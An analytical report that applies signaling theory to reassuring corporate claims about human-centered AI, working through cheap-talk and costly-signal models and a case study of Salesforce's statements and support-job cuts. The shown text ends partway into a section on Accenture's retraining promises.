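# Reassuring claims about human-centered AI: which ones commit the speaker to anything

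## What cheap talk and costly signals are

Human-centered AI loosely means AI that helps the people who use it or work beside it and leaves them in control. Software vendors, consulting firms and industry analysts all favor the phrase, and they assure people that AI will assist workers rather than replace them, that a person will stay in charge, and that the company follows responsible-AI principles. Many of these assurances may be sincere, but a company with no such intentions can make the same claims just as easily, so listeners can't tell which are sincere from the words alone.

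Economists have studied this difficulty since the early 1970s under the name of signaling theory, the study of when a better-informed party's words or actions should change the mind of a less-informed one. This report uses two of the theory's terms throughout. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker, and cannot be checked by an outsider such as a court. A costly signal is a statement or action that costs a speaker more if it does not truly apply to them than if it does.

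### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

An assistance claim is the claim that AI will help staff do their work and will not replace them. Vendors of workplace software have a reason to make it, because the executive who signs the contract needs the cooperation of the people who will use the product, and a product with a reputation for eliminating jobs is harder to install. Employers who buy the software repeat the claim to their own staff and benefit more immediately. Staff who believe it stay on and explain how they do their work, and a new system depends on that knowledge.

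An oversight claim is a claim that a person reviews or makes the decisions in which AI is used. The listeners are often patients, customers, regulators and judges. If they believe a company's claim, the company gets less scrutiny and perhaps less legal exposure. The main example below is the health insurer UnitedHealth, which has promised that clinicians make its coverage decisions.

A principles claim is the claim that a company builds or uses AI according to published responsible-AI or safety principles. It can help a developer recruit engineers, win customers in regulated industries and persuade lawmakers to let the industry set its own rules.

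Consulting and analyst firms differ from vendors because much of what they sell is advice. A consultancy that says workers can retrain for an AI-heavy workplace is also describing a service it sells. (Accenture, whose retraining promises get their own section, is also a very large employer.) Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell research to executives who are deciding whether to cut staff, and a striking forecast brings the firms attention whatever it predicts. If the forecast is wrong, the people who lost or kept their jobs bear most of the consequences, while the firm loses some of its reputation for accuracy if someone checks the forecast later.

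The same incentives produce boasts about AI. AI washing means overstating what a company does with AI, including blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. An executive may prefer to tell investors that software now does the work than to admit that the company hired too many people. Sounding like a confession doesn't make "AI let us cut these jobs" more credible than "AI will cut no jobs."

### When free words are still worth hearing

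*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the standard definition of cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". A press release about putting people first fits all three adjectives, but a union contract clause forbidding layoffs for two years fits none, because breaking it is costly, it limits what the employer may do, and an arbitrator can read it.

Cheap talk can be informative, as Farrell and Rabin show with a simple example. A company, Rayco, wants to put a new hire, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability and Rayco does not. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to overstate her ability. She tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her without a diploma or a reference. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance,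 Sally wants it whatever her ability. She then says her ability is high even when it is low, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. The assistance claim usually fails this test. An employer who plans to keep its staff wants them to believe their jobs are safe, but so does an employer who plans to cut a third of its staff, perhaps even more, because workers who expect layoffs start looking for other jobs at once and the best ones leave first.

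The assistance claim is also partly a promise, so a further test is whether it is self-committing. Farrell and Rabin use that term for a statement of intent that the speaker has reason to carry out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" is self-committing when said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with. "I will work hard if you will" is not self-committing in a joint project where each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two hard workers get 7 each, but a partner who slacks while the other works hard gets 8, so neither has a reason to keep the promise.

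If staff believe the promise "Help us build this system and your job is safe," their employer can end up with more reason to break it. They teach the system what they know, and the better they teach it, the cheaper it becomes to do without them. For some employers, good software will instead make trained staff more valuable. The promise is then self-committing, meaning that the employer has a reason to keep it if staff believe it. Which case applies depends on the work and the software, and the employer usually knows more about both than the staff do.

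### The Crawford and Sobel model

Sally's two jobs are extreme cases, in which she either has no reason to lie or always wants the same job. Most companies fall somewhere between. A vendor may win a sale by exaggerating how much control people have over its product. But if it exaggerates wildly, the customer may dismiss its checkers, rely on reviews that never take place and then demand its money back. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker wants to exaggerate by a limited amount.

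When their model is applied to an oversight claim, t is the true degree of human control in a deployment, from 0 (the software decides alone) to 1 (a person makes every decision). The vendor knows t, but the audience knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After hearing the vendor's claim, the audience forms an estimate, a, which it wants to be as close as possible to t. The vendor wants a to be as close as possible to t + b, where b is how much it would like the audience to overestimate t. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between a and the value it prefers. The audience also knows b.

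Exact reports will not stay honest here. If the audience took every figure at face value, a vendor with control of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b, and the audience would learn to discount the figures. But coarse statements can still be informative. Suppose the vendor has only two phrases, "people are in control" and "the system is largely automated", and uses the favorable one whenever t is above a cut-off c.

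An audience that understands this habit will estimate the middle of the relevant range. After the favorable phrase the range runs from c to 1, so the estimate is (1 + c)/2. After the unfavorable phrase it runs from 0 to c, and the estimate is c/2. For the habit to be stable, a vendor whose deployment sits exactly at c must be indifferent between the two phrases, since otherwise vendors just above or below would switch. It is indifferent when the estimate it would most like, c + b, lies halfway between the two estimates it can get:

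c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

If b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and vendors use the same favorable phrase for every deployment above that, whether a person makes one decision in three or all of them. The audience's estimate is 0.65 after the favorable phrase and 0.15 after the unfavorable one. A vendor at 0.25 uses the unfavorable phrase because it wants the estimate to be 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. The unfavorable phrase is therefore believable. It is also more informative, because it moves the estimate further from its starting point of 0.5.

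The same words mean less as the speaker's bias grows:

| Bias b | Cut-off, 1/2 − 2b | Share of deployments described favorably | Audience's estimate after the favorable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 100% | 0.50 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off is zero, so every vendor uses the favorable phrase and the audience is left with the estimate it started with. Economists call this pooling, where honest and dishonest speakers say the same thing, as opposed to separating, where they behave differently and the audience can tell them apart. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) similarly note that the equilibrium meaning of the words "High" and "Low" shifts with the speaker's bias. "Human in the loop" can lose its meaning in this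 way even if its dictionary definition stays the same.

A richer vocabulary does not help much. Three grades of description can be credible only if b is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. The grades also cover uneven ranges. At b = 0.05, the three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1, so the most flattering description covers more than half of all deployments. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such partitions exist, but their corrected proof confirmed the theorem.

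The model assumes that the audience knows b and reasons well about it, which real audiences may not do. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests they should. Cheap talk is then more informative than the model implies, but also more dangerous, because listeners are less likely to challenge it. Blume and colleagues describe a version in which lying has a cost and some listeners are naive. Speakers exaggerate, sophisticated listeners discount the exaggeration, and naive listeners are fooled. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the scale of possible claims has a top, and exaggeration causes speakers to bunch there. "Full human oversight" is at about the top of the scale for oversight claims.

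Vendors also speak to several audiences at once. Blume and colleagues summarize work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons on how one listener's presence can change what a speaker says to another. This can keep the speaker honest, since a vendor tempted to overstate automation to the finance director and understate it to the staff has trouble doing both in one public statement. It can also prevent honesty when the speaker would tell one listener the truth in private but doesn't want the other to hear it. An employer may be frank with its board about planned cuts as long as the minutes stay confidential. Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells staff about the same software is therefore useful.

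### What makes a signal costly

If speakers make the same free claims whether or not they mean them, a sincere speaker needs another way to stand out. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how a costly signal can distinguish people even when it produces nothing useful. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, but it can see their education. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, because the more productive workers find studying easier.

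Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group gets no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive group gets y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief about education keeps proving correct even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. Spence's critical assumption was that signaling costs are lower for people who have the quality in question. If everyone faces the same costs and rewards, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from a diploma.

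A company's pledge not to cut staff can work in the same way. Suppose there are two kinds of employer. Keepers intend to keep their staff, but a bad year may force them to make cuts, which happens with probability 0.1. Cutters expect the software to take over much of the work, and they cut staff with probability 0.8. Being believed is worth 10 to either kind, because it makes recruitment easier and staff calmer. Each can sign a pledge to pay a penalty F if it cuts staff.

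- A keeper expects to pay 0.1 × F, so signing is worthwhile if F is below 100.
- A cutter expects to pay 0.8 × F, so signing is worthwhile if F is below 12.5.

Only a penalty between 12.5 and 100 separates keepers from cutters. At F = 5, a cutter expects to lose 4 and gain 10, so it signs the pledge. At F = 150, even a keeper expects to lose 15, so neither type signs. At F = 20, a keeper expects to lose 2 and gain 10, so it signs, while a cutter expects to lose 16 and declines. A staff member who sees the signature can then conclude that the employer is a keeper, though a keeper still cuts one time in ten.

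All this assumes that every breach comes to light. Suppose half go unnoticed because the company calls the cuts a reorganization or moves the work to a contractor. At F = 20, the cutter's expected penalty then drops from 16 to 8, less than the 10 it gains by pledging, so cutters pledge too. The audience may eventually notice, which would make the pledge worth less than 10. If its worth falls in proportion to the audience's belief that the signer is a keeper, and the two kinds of employer are equally common, then in equilibrium a quarter of cutters sign and the audience gives a signed pledge an 80% chance of coming from a keeper. Restoring full separation, where only keepers pledge, takes a penalty between 25 and 200. The penalty needed to deter cutters rises in inverse proportion to the chance of detection, so a mild clause that is enforced can deter them more than a severe one that isn't.

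A large enough penalty may also lead a cutter that has already signed the pledge to keep its staff, because cutting no longer pays. The pledge then increases the number of employers who keep their staff, as well as identifying those who would have done so anyway. The example leaves out this effect because it fixes the probabilities.

Unlike the pledge, a plain announcement that AI will not replace anyone has no penalty attached. Some employers will not bother to make one, and a few cutters may be reluctant to. If 90% of keepers and 80% of cutters make the announcement, then among 100 employers of each kind, 170 make it, and 90 of those are keepers. A listener who started out thinking the two kinds equally likely would raise their belief that the speaker is a keeper from 50% to only 53%. Silence is more informative, because only 10 of the 30 employers who stay quiet are keepers, which lowers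 the belief to 33%.

LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes something close to this on an online labor market, where freelancers could state for free how many hours a week they had available. These statements were useful at first, but eventually 88.6% of workers marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed limited availability.

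A team at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy then tested an "Available Now" badge that cost workers about $0.30 a week. In a ten-week experiment with 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers, the team hid the badge from a random half of employers. Nearly 40% of active workers rented one. Employers who could see the badges signed about 2.6% more contracts than those who could not.

Spence's condition can hold even when everyone pays the same price, because sorting depends on costs net of benefits. Here the benefit presumably differed, since a worker with no free hours has little use for more invitations, even at 30 cents. The effect was modest, and a company deciding whether to reassure 50,000 employees has far more at stake than a freelancer with a free afternoon. A trivial expense, such as joining an industry pledge or printing a brochure, would therefore not sort companies in the same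 way.

### Four kinds of cost

A penalty for breaking a promise is only one way to make a claim costly. In an October 2023 brief on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals into four types. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study in international relations, arrives at the same four by distinguishing whether the speaker bears the cost when it gives the signal or later, and whether the cost depends on the speaker keeping its word. The last column of the table adds workplace examples.

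| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Does keeping its word change the bill? | Example from CSET | Workplace illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it reneges | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models | A contract with a penalty for layoffs |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities | A training center, built before the software arrives |
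| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification of AI systems | A standing team of human reviewers |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover them by following through | Investments in more interpretable AI models | A deposit that returns to the company if headcount holds |

The pledge in the worked example ties the employer's hands. With a sunk cost, the money is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise, so the spending is informative only if the purchase is worth more to a sincere company than to an insincere one. A training center may pass that test, because an employer that plans to dismiss its staff has less use for one, though it could still train the people it intends to keep. A company can stop paying installment costs, a weakness Quek discusses at length. The review team is a signal only while it exists, and an outsider who saw it at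 the launch may not notice when it shrinks from forty people to four. Quek suggests that such signals may need a hand-tying device.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind. For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, low-cost signals were no more credible than costless ones, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs, however, raised credibility even when they were low. In the pledge example, likewise, there is no separation at F = 5 and complete separation at F = 20. Quek studied signals between states, and employees judging an employer may react differently, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of token gestures.

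CSET classifies public commitments and unilateral policy statements as tying hands, which is the part of its list most open to dispute. A policy statement ties hands only if someone will penalize the company for abandoning it. CSET counts reputational and political losses as well as monetary ones, so in its view customers, voters or employees can impose the penalty, and sometimes they do. Spence noted that his job seekers need expensive signals partly because they are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A software vendor returns to its customers every year and has a name to protect, so large companies deserve some credit that anonymous speakers do not. But breaking a commitment hurts a company's reputation only if the audience finds out, and a company that expects the subject to be forgotten in two years has little reputation at stake.

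In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) is more skeptical of claims about principles, arguing that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They do so only where companies that make them reliably behave differently from companies that do not. She proposes asking how hard a signal is to send without performing the associated action. She also argues that a signal costly enough to be convincing may be incompatible with staying competitive. A developer that could prove its principles only by giving up its best customers might sincerely hold them and still decline. The absence of such proof is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than critics sometimes suppose.

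Corporate climate policy has a longer record than AI, so it can help show whether the distinction between cheap talk and costly signals identifies better companies in practice. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities, and measured the gap between the quality of each company's voluntary climate disclosure and its emissions in the 2023 financial year. Companies that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental equipment had smaller gaps. Members of flagship stock indexes had larger gaps, as did supporters of a voluntary disclosure framework, although very few companies in the sample had declined to support it.

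The pattern fits signaling theory, but it is not strong evidence. Renewable power directly lowers a company's measured emissions, so part of that result follows almost automatically. When the researchers swapped one disclosure rating for another, the stock-index effect disappeared but the renewable-energy effect remained. Outside validation of a company's climate targets was not selected for their final model. An audit therefore does not guarantee good conduct, and much depends on what the auditor examines.

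### What silence gives away

In the free-claim example, the employers that said nothing fell from 50% to 33%. Silence can be far more damaging when a fact is easy to check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using boxes of apples. The buyer knows only that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples afterward and a false label has consequences.

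If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Among sellers who stay silent, the one with the most apples always gains by speaking up, so in the end only a seller with an empty box stays silent. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year. In this setting a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway.

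Some facts about human oversight can be counted, as apples can. A company that uses software to screen applications can count how many decisions a person reviewed, how long each review took and how often the reviewer overruled the software. If it has those figures but says only that "humans are involved", a reader who follows Grossman's reasoning should assume the figures are low.

The argument relies on strong conditions: the buyer must know that the seller knows, checking must be cheap, and disclosure must cost nothing. A company may have no figures, or may have them and fear handing them to competitors and plaintiffs. Suppose that half of all companies have never measured how far people control their software, and that true control is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Silence might now mean ignorance, so the audience should not read it as zero. If companies publish their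 figures only when these are better than what silence implies, the audience should read silence as about 0.41. Companies with figures above that level disclose them, and those with lower figures stay silent, so the audience can't tell them from companies that never measured. It is therefore useful to ask a company whether it keeps such figures, because a credible "yes" rules out ignorance as the reason for its silence.

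The argument also does not apply to claims that nobody could check. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. "Our AI is human-centered" is similarly vague, so a company's failure to make the claim reveals little. For qualities that are hard to check directly, Grossman proposes a warranty on something that is easy to observe. A buyer cannot inspect the workmanship inside a car but can tell when it breaks down, so a maker confident in the workmanship can guarantee against breakdowns. Buyers will then be suspicious of a maker who offers less than a full guarantee. An insurer cannot easily prove that its clinicians think hard about each case, but it could promise to pay a patient extra whenever an appeal overturns a denial.

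### Five questions to ask of any claim

The cases below include Salesforce's support jobs, New York State's layoff form, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and what companies tell investors on earnings calls. Five questions apply to each.

1. What was said? "We have no plans to cut jobs" and "we will not cut jobs" differ by a whole promise, and only an exact wording can turn out to be false.
2. To whom? Staff, customers, investors and regulators want to hear different things, and false statements to some of them carry legal penalties.
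3. What does it cost the speaker if the claim is false? The cost may be a fine, a refund, a lost contract or some embarrassment, and it has to be large enough to put off a company that does not mean what it says.
4. Can an outsider check? The price of a breach counts only in proportion to the chance that someone detects it.
5. What happened?

The last question usually yields the most information, as the example of the keepers and cutters shows. The claim alone raised the listener's estimate that the company was a keeper from 50% to 53%. If the company then cuts staff, the estimate falls to 12%. If it does not, the estimate rises to 84%. Neither outcome makes the listener certain, because some sincere employers have a terrible year and some cutters never make the cuts. A company's explanation of why it broke its word can therefore still matter, especially when it points to something outsiders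 can check, such as a collapse in orders that began before the software arrived.

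## Salesforce: AI that assists staff, and 4,000 fewer support jobs

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep track of their customers, and many of its users work in sales or customer support. Since late 2024 the company has centered its strategy on Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks, such as answering a customer's question, without a person directing each step. Salesforce also uses Agentforce in its own support department, so its founder and chief executive, Marc Benioff, talks about AI and jobs as both a seller of AI and an employer.

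### What Benioff said, and when

In December 2024, months before the reassurances that drew attention, Benioff told a podcast that Salesforce would have "less support engineers next year because we have an agentic layer". He said the company would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its engineering teams more than 30% more productive, but it would hire another 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople. Martin (2024) reported in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* that Benioff still expected the company to be larger in five years.

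Early in 2025 Salesforce began using Agentforce on its customer help site. By July Benioff was publicly disagreeing with the heads of AI companies who predicted mass unemployment. At the AI for Good Global Summit he said of AI that "it's not going to be some huge mass layoff of white collar workers" (quoted in McCann, 2025, *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*).

Benioff gave his reasons in an interview published on July 30 (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). He said AI models were perhaps 50% or 60% accurate by themselves and about 90% accurate with Salesforce's data, so a person still had to check their work. He added, "I think AI augments people, but I don't know if it necessarily replaces them."

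In an interview that another podcast released thirty days later, on August 29, Benioff said he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to roughly 5,000 "because I need less heads". He said AI agents now handled half of customer conversations and people the other half. Burleigh (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service jobs*, compared this with the July interview and called it a change of tune.

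In February 2026 another round of cuts at Salesforce eliminated fewer than 1,000 roles, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Business Insider. In April Benioff announced on X that the company was hiring "1,000 new grads & interns" to work on its AI products. Angelo (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs*, reports both events and notes that a spokesperson had nothing to add to the post. Because the 1,000 includes interns, who usually leave after a few months, the number of permanent jobs is unclear.

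On May 27, 2026, Benioff told investors, "We're not hiring more engineers". Burleigh (2026) reports in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* that the company was growing mostly in sales and that the number of engineers had stayed at around 15,000 for about two years. That is compatible with the April announcement if the graduates replace engineers who leave.

Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) presented a similar statement as news in June. But its wording and 30% figure match what Benioff said in December 2024, so the article probably repeats the older remark.

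Salesforce made two more rounds of cuts that summer. In June it listed 86 jobs in a California notice and cut others in Washington state and abroad (Sunil, 2026, *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*). In August it gave notice of 133 more cuts in California and Washington. Many of the Washington jobs were in engineering. Salesforce did not mention AI in the August notices (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*).

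### Where the support staff went

Benioff described the fall from 9,000 to 5,000 support jobs as a "rebalance". Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* quotes him as saying, "I can now put those people into sales." The company told reporters that it no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", meaning that it had stopped replacing people who left. It also said it had "successfully redeployed hundreds of employees" into sales, professional services and similar work, a more modest claim than Benioff's remark, which might lead a listener to conclude that most of the 4,000 had new jobs at Salesforce.

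Salesforce gave a longer account on April 29, 2026, but still put the figure at "hundreds". Taken literally, that means 200 to 999 people, or 5% to 25% of the 4,000, so at least 3,000 positions disappeared in some other way.

Resignations could explain a large part of that. Benioff said a caller "a year ago" would have been dealing with 9,000 people. If the whole drop took one year, a third of the department must have left without being replaced, on top of those who moved. That is a lot for skilled technical staff, though perhaps not for customer support, where turnover is often high. If the drop took two years, turnover of about 18% a year would be enough. Some of the 4,000 may have been contractors, and some may have been laid off. Salesforce cut around 1,000 roles across the company in February 2025.

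Nobody outside Salesforce can say how many people left or why. Morgan, in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*, found no filing or press release that confirmed 4,000 layoffs, and no clear dates for the reduction. American layoff notices would not settle the matter, because they leave out people who resign, transfer or work abroad. Total headcount rose from 76,453 in January 2025 to roughly 80,000 in August 2026, but Salesforce bought the data company Informatica in between, so the totals don't show how many support staff left.

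Salesforce did redeploy support engineers, and doing so cost money. Some found new roles through an internal job marketplace, while others moved as a group or were matched to specific openings. Salesforce (2026) names several of them, including Ankita Piludaria, who moved from technical support to contract renewals and trained for an extended period before taking a full workload. People could do additional training during working hours.

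In the same account the company argues that the cost of keeping such people is "almost always less than the cost of letting them go". If that were true, a promise to keep support staff would be self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because the employer would have its own reasons to keep it. But Salesforce moved at most one person for every four jobs the department lost. Its conduct fits a weaker rule, that keeping experienced people makes financial sense when a growing department has room for them.

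The boast needs as much checking as the reassurance. In July Benioff said AI had reduced support costs by 17%, much less than the 44% fall in support staff. Perhaps the jobs cut were lower-paid, some of the savings went to the software, or costs had yet to catch up with the departures. The reported resolution rates also differ. Kahn's article credits the agents with resolving 85% of customer service inquiries, while the company's later account gives a rate of 63% for the first few months.

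Benioff also had reasons to give AI the credit. When Salesforce laid off about 7,000 people in January 2023, he admitted that it had "hired too many people" during the pandemic, and some of the later reduction in staff may be part of the same correction. The timing of his podcast remark also helped. McCann (2025), in *Examining the Timing of Salesforce's AI-Fueled Job Cuts Announcement*, observes that it spread just before the company gave investors a forecast that some analysts found disappointing.

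A rival's experience suggests that the software did not make the cuts unavoidable. ServiceNow, which also sells business software, reportedly kept its headcount steady although its AI agents handled 75% of support queries. The comparison comes from critics cited in Mitchell (2025), *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*. ServiceNow may have been growing faster or had fewer support staff to begin with.

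### The five questions

Benioff hedged his July statement so heavily that little in it could turn out false. He used "I think", "I don't know" and "necessarily", and a department can shrink by 44% without a "huge mass layoff". Kahn asked a question with a checkable answer, whether support workers were moving to other roles or the workforce was shrinking. Benioff replied that he was "constantly moving people around and reshaping the company". He gave no number, though he presumably had one. Grossman's argument about sellers who stay silent implies that a listener should have suspected the number was not reassuring.

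Benioff was addressing readers of a business magazine, who include Salesforce's customers, investors and employees. None of them had a claim against the company when the support department shrank, because he had promised nothing and, unlike an employer who signs a pledge with a penalty, had put no money at risk. Reporters did embarrass him by comparing his two statements within days. There is no sign that buyers minded. Salesforce said in September 2025 that 12,500 companies were building on Agentforce, up from 8,000 three months earlier.

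Outsiders could not check the claim when he made it. They learned about the 4,000 positions only because he volunteered the figure on a podcast.

Whether Benioff's reassurance has held up depends on who heard it. Salesforce as a whole has not shrunk, so an economist worried about mass unemployment could say he has been right so far. But a support engineer who took comfort from "the humans are not going away" worked in a department that had already lost thousands of positions or was about to lose them.

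### Three readings of the reassurance

The timing is the best evidence that Benioff was insincere. If the support department shrank evenly over the year before the podcast, it was already down to about 5,500 when Kahn interviewed him in July. He had also predicted the decline the previous December, so it is hard to believe he didn't know about it. But an executive who wanted to hide the cuts would hardly have told Kahn that support costs had fallen by 17%, or boasted about the staff numbers a month later.

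Thirty days is very little time for the technology to have improved enough to explain the change, if Benioff meant what he said, and Agentforce had been answering customers since early in the year. His opinion of the technology didn't change much afterward either. Martin's *AI Can't Replace Software Engineers Yet, Marc Benioff Says* reports that in 2026 he said of coding that "the model still cannot operate autonomously" and that Salesforce still needed its engineers. Improved technology is a better explanation for engineering, where he told investors that the new coding agents had brought "even more dramatic capabilities" that year.

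Or perhaps he meant something narrower by "replace" than his listeners understood. In the July interview he repeatedly spoke of "wholesale replacement" and asked where to find the robots that could take over whole departments. By that definition AI had replaced nobody at Salesforce, because 5,000 support staff remained and, by the company's account, many positions ended when someone resigned or transferred. Employees are likely to hear a broader promise that there will still be as much work for people like them.

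This last reading explains the most, including why Benioff could say both things so openly and why the company was still talking about augmenting people in 2026. It doesn't entirely clear him, because a speaker who knows the audience will hear the broader promise benefits as if he had made it. On this reading, people in the department also learn almost nothing from the reassurance, since it stays true while the department loses 44% of its positions.

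Internal records could distinguish the three readings:

| Evidence | If he was insincere | If technology overtook him | If "replace" was narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing plan for support, early 2025 | Already close to 5,000 | Close to 9,000, revised later | Close to 5,000, mostly through unfilled vacancies |
| Why people left the department | Many dismissals | Departures rise after the software improves | Mostly resignations and transfers |
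| What managers told support staff before July | Their jobs were safe | Their jobs were safe, followed by a correction | The department would shrink, with help to move |

Salesforce could break down the reduction of 4,000 support jobs into transfers, resignations, dismissals and contractors in one line of a press release, without revealing much to competitors.

### Reassuring workers while selling savings

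Benioff's two statements also suit two groups that Salesforce needs. The executives who buy support software want to spend less on support, and most of that spending is pay. Their employees, who must cooperate for the software to work, want to keep their jobs. Salesforce calls itself "customer zero" for its own products, so its support department serves as a demonstration for buyers. When analysts asked about the 4,000 fewer support jobs on the September 2025 earnings call, Benioff said Salesforce could "reduce everybody's support cost".

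Salesforce sometimes gives both messages at once. Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) reports a senior Salesforce official as saying that the company is building "digital labour platforms" and using AI to augment people. Benioff was blunter with investors in May 2026, telling them that not hiring more engineers was "a key part of our margin story" (CRN, *Salesforce Q1 FY2027 Earnings*).

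The same software can both assist workers and reduce their number, so the claim that it assists staff can be true even when jobs are cut. Suppose it lets each support worker handle 1.8 times as many cases. It assists every worker who remains, and 5,000 people can now do what 9,000 did. Keeping all 9,000 jobs would require 80% more cases, but the number of support cases at Salesforce fell.

Sales was different because the department had a backlog. By Benioff's count, Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers in 26 years because it didn't have enough staff. AI agents were now contacting more than 10,000 a week, which gave salespeople more leads to follow up, and the company hired more salespeople. So an employee who hears that AI will "augment" the team should ask whether the team has a backlog, and whether customers would want more of its work if it became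 cheaper.

### How Salesforce charges for AI agents

Business software companies have traditionally charged per seat, meaning a fee for each person who uses the product, so they lose revenue when a customer cuts staff. Suppose a customer pays $2,000 a year for each of 100 support workers. If AI halves the team, the vendor loses $100,000 a year. But if the software completes 500,000 tasks a year and the vendor charges for each, any price above 20 cents per task more than makes up the loss.

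In May 2025 Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which customers use up as the software does work, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. It still sells seats, or per-user licenses. Barchart reports from the May 2026 call that seven of the ten largest deals that quarter added seats, and that six were unlimited license agreements that included Flex Credits. The customers who used AI agents most also increased their total spending with Salesforce by 1.5 times in a year, according to Zacks.

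The added seats are modest evidence for the assistance claim, since customers that expected to employ far fewer people would have little reason to buy more. They are weak evidence about support jobs, because a customer could add seats in sales while its support department shrinks, as Salesforce itself did. Unlimited agreements complicate the evidence further, because under a flat fee the vendor gains nothing from an extra user until the contract comes up for renewal.

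Charging by use gives Salesforce a financial stake in its claim that the software can do the work, because customers will stop using agents that fail and stop buying credits. But Salesforce earns the same fee for a completed task whether the task clears a backlog or replaces a person, so this pricing gives it no stake in the claim that customers will keep their staff.

A vendor that wanted to back its claim that AI assists staff could offer a discount to customers whose support headcount held steady for two years. It would then be giving up revenue for the outcome it says it wants. Buyers who planned cuts would turn the discount down, and their employees could take that as a sign of the cuts.

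## Accenture: retraining promises and staff exits

The consulting firm Accenture advises companies on using AI and often builds and runs the systems for them. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture's $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people*, quotes Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, as calling the firm "a good lesson in something that I'm advising CEOs all about". Clients can therefore compare her advice with what Accenture did to its own staff.

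### What clients, staff and investors heard

Accenture's *Fact Sheet* says the company aims to lead in "the safe, widespread adoption of AI". Its accounts of client projects are more specific about workers. In Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), Sweet describes an energy company that now uses AI to monitor thousands of wells. Accenture expected the system to cut costs by up to 22%, and she said people could "now focus on higher-value work". She also said the client already had "a leaner field workforce", but didn't give its size before or after. At Ecolab, a water and hygiene company, software now does about 60% of the work of matching customer payments to bills, which people used to do entirely by hand. She didn't say what those people do now.

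Accenture makes a different promise on a page about its workforce in India, where it says it wants people to feel "better off for working at Accenture", partly because they gain "marketable skills". An employer can keep that promise even to someone it dismisses, because that person still has the skills.

Sweet told investors more about dismissals on the September 25, 2025 call, where she described a three-part plan. Retraining, which she called "upskilling", was the "primary strategy". Accenture was also "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom retraining was "not a viable path for the skills we need". The third part was to look for ways to run the company more efficiently, including with AI.

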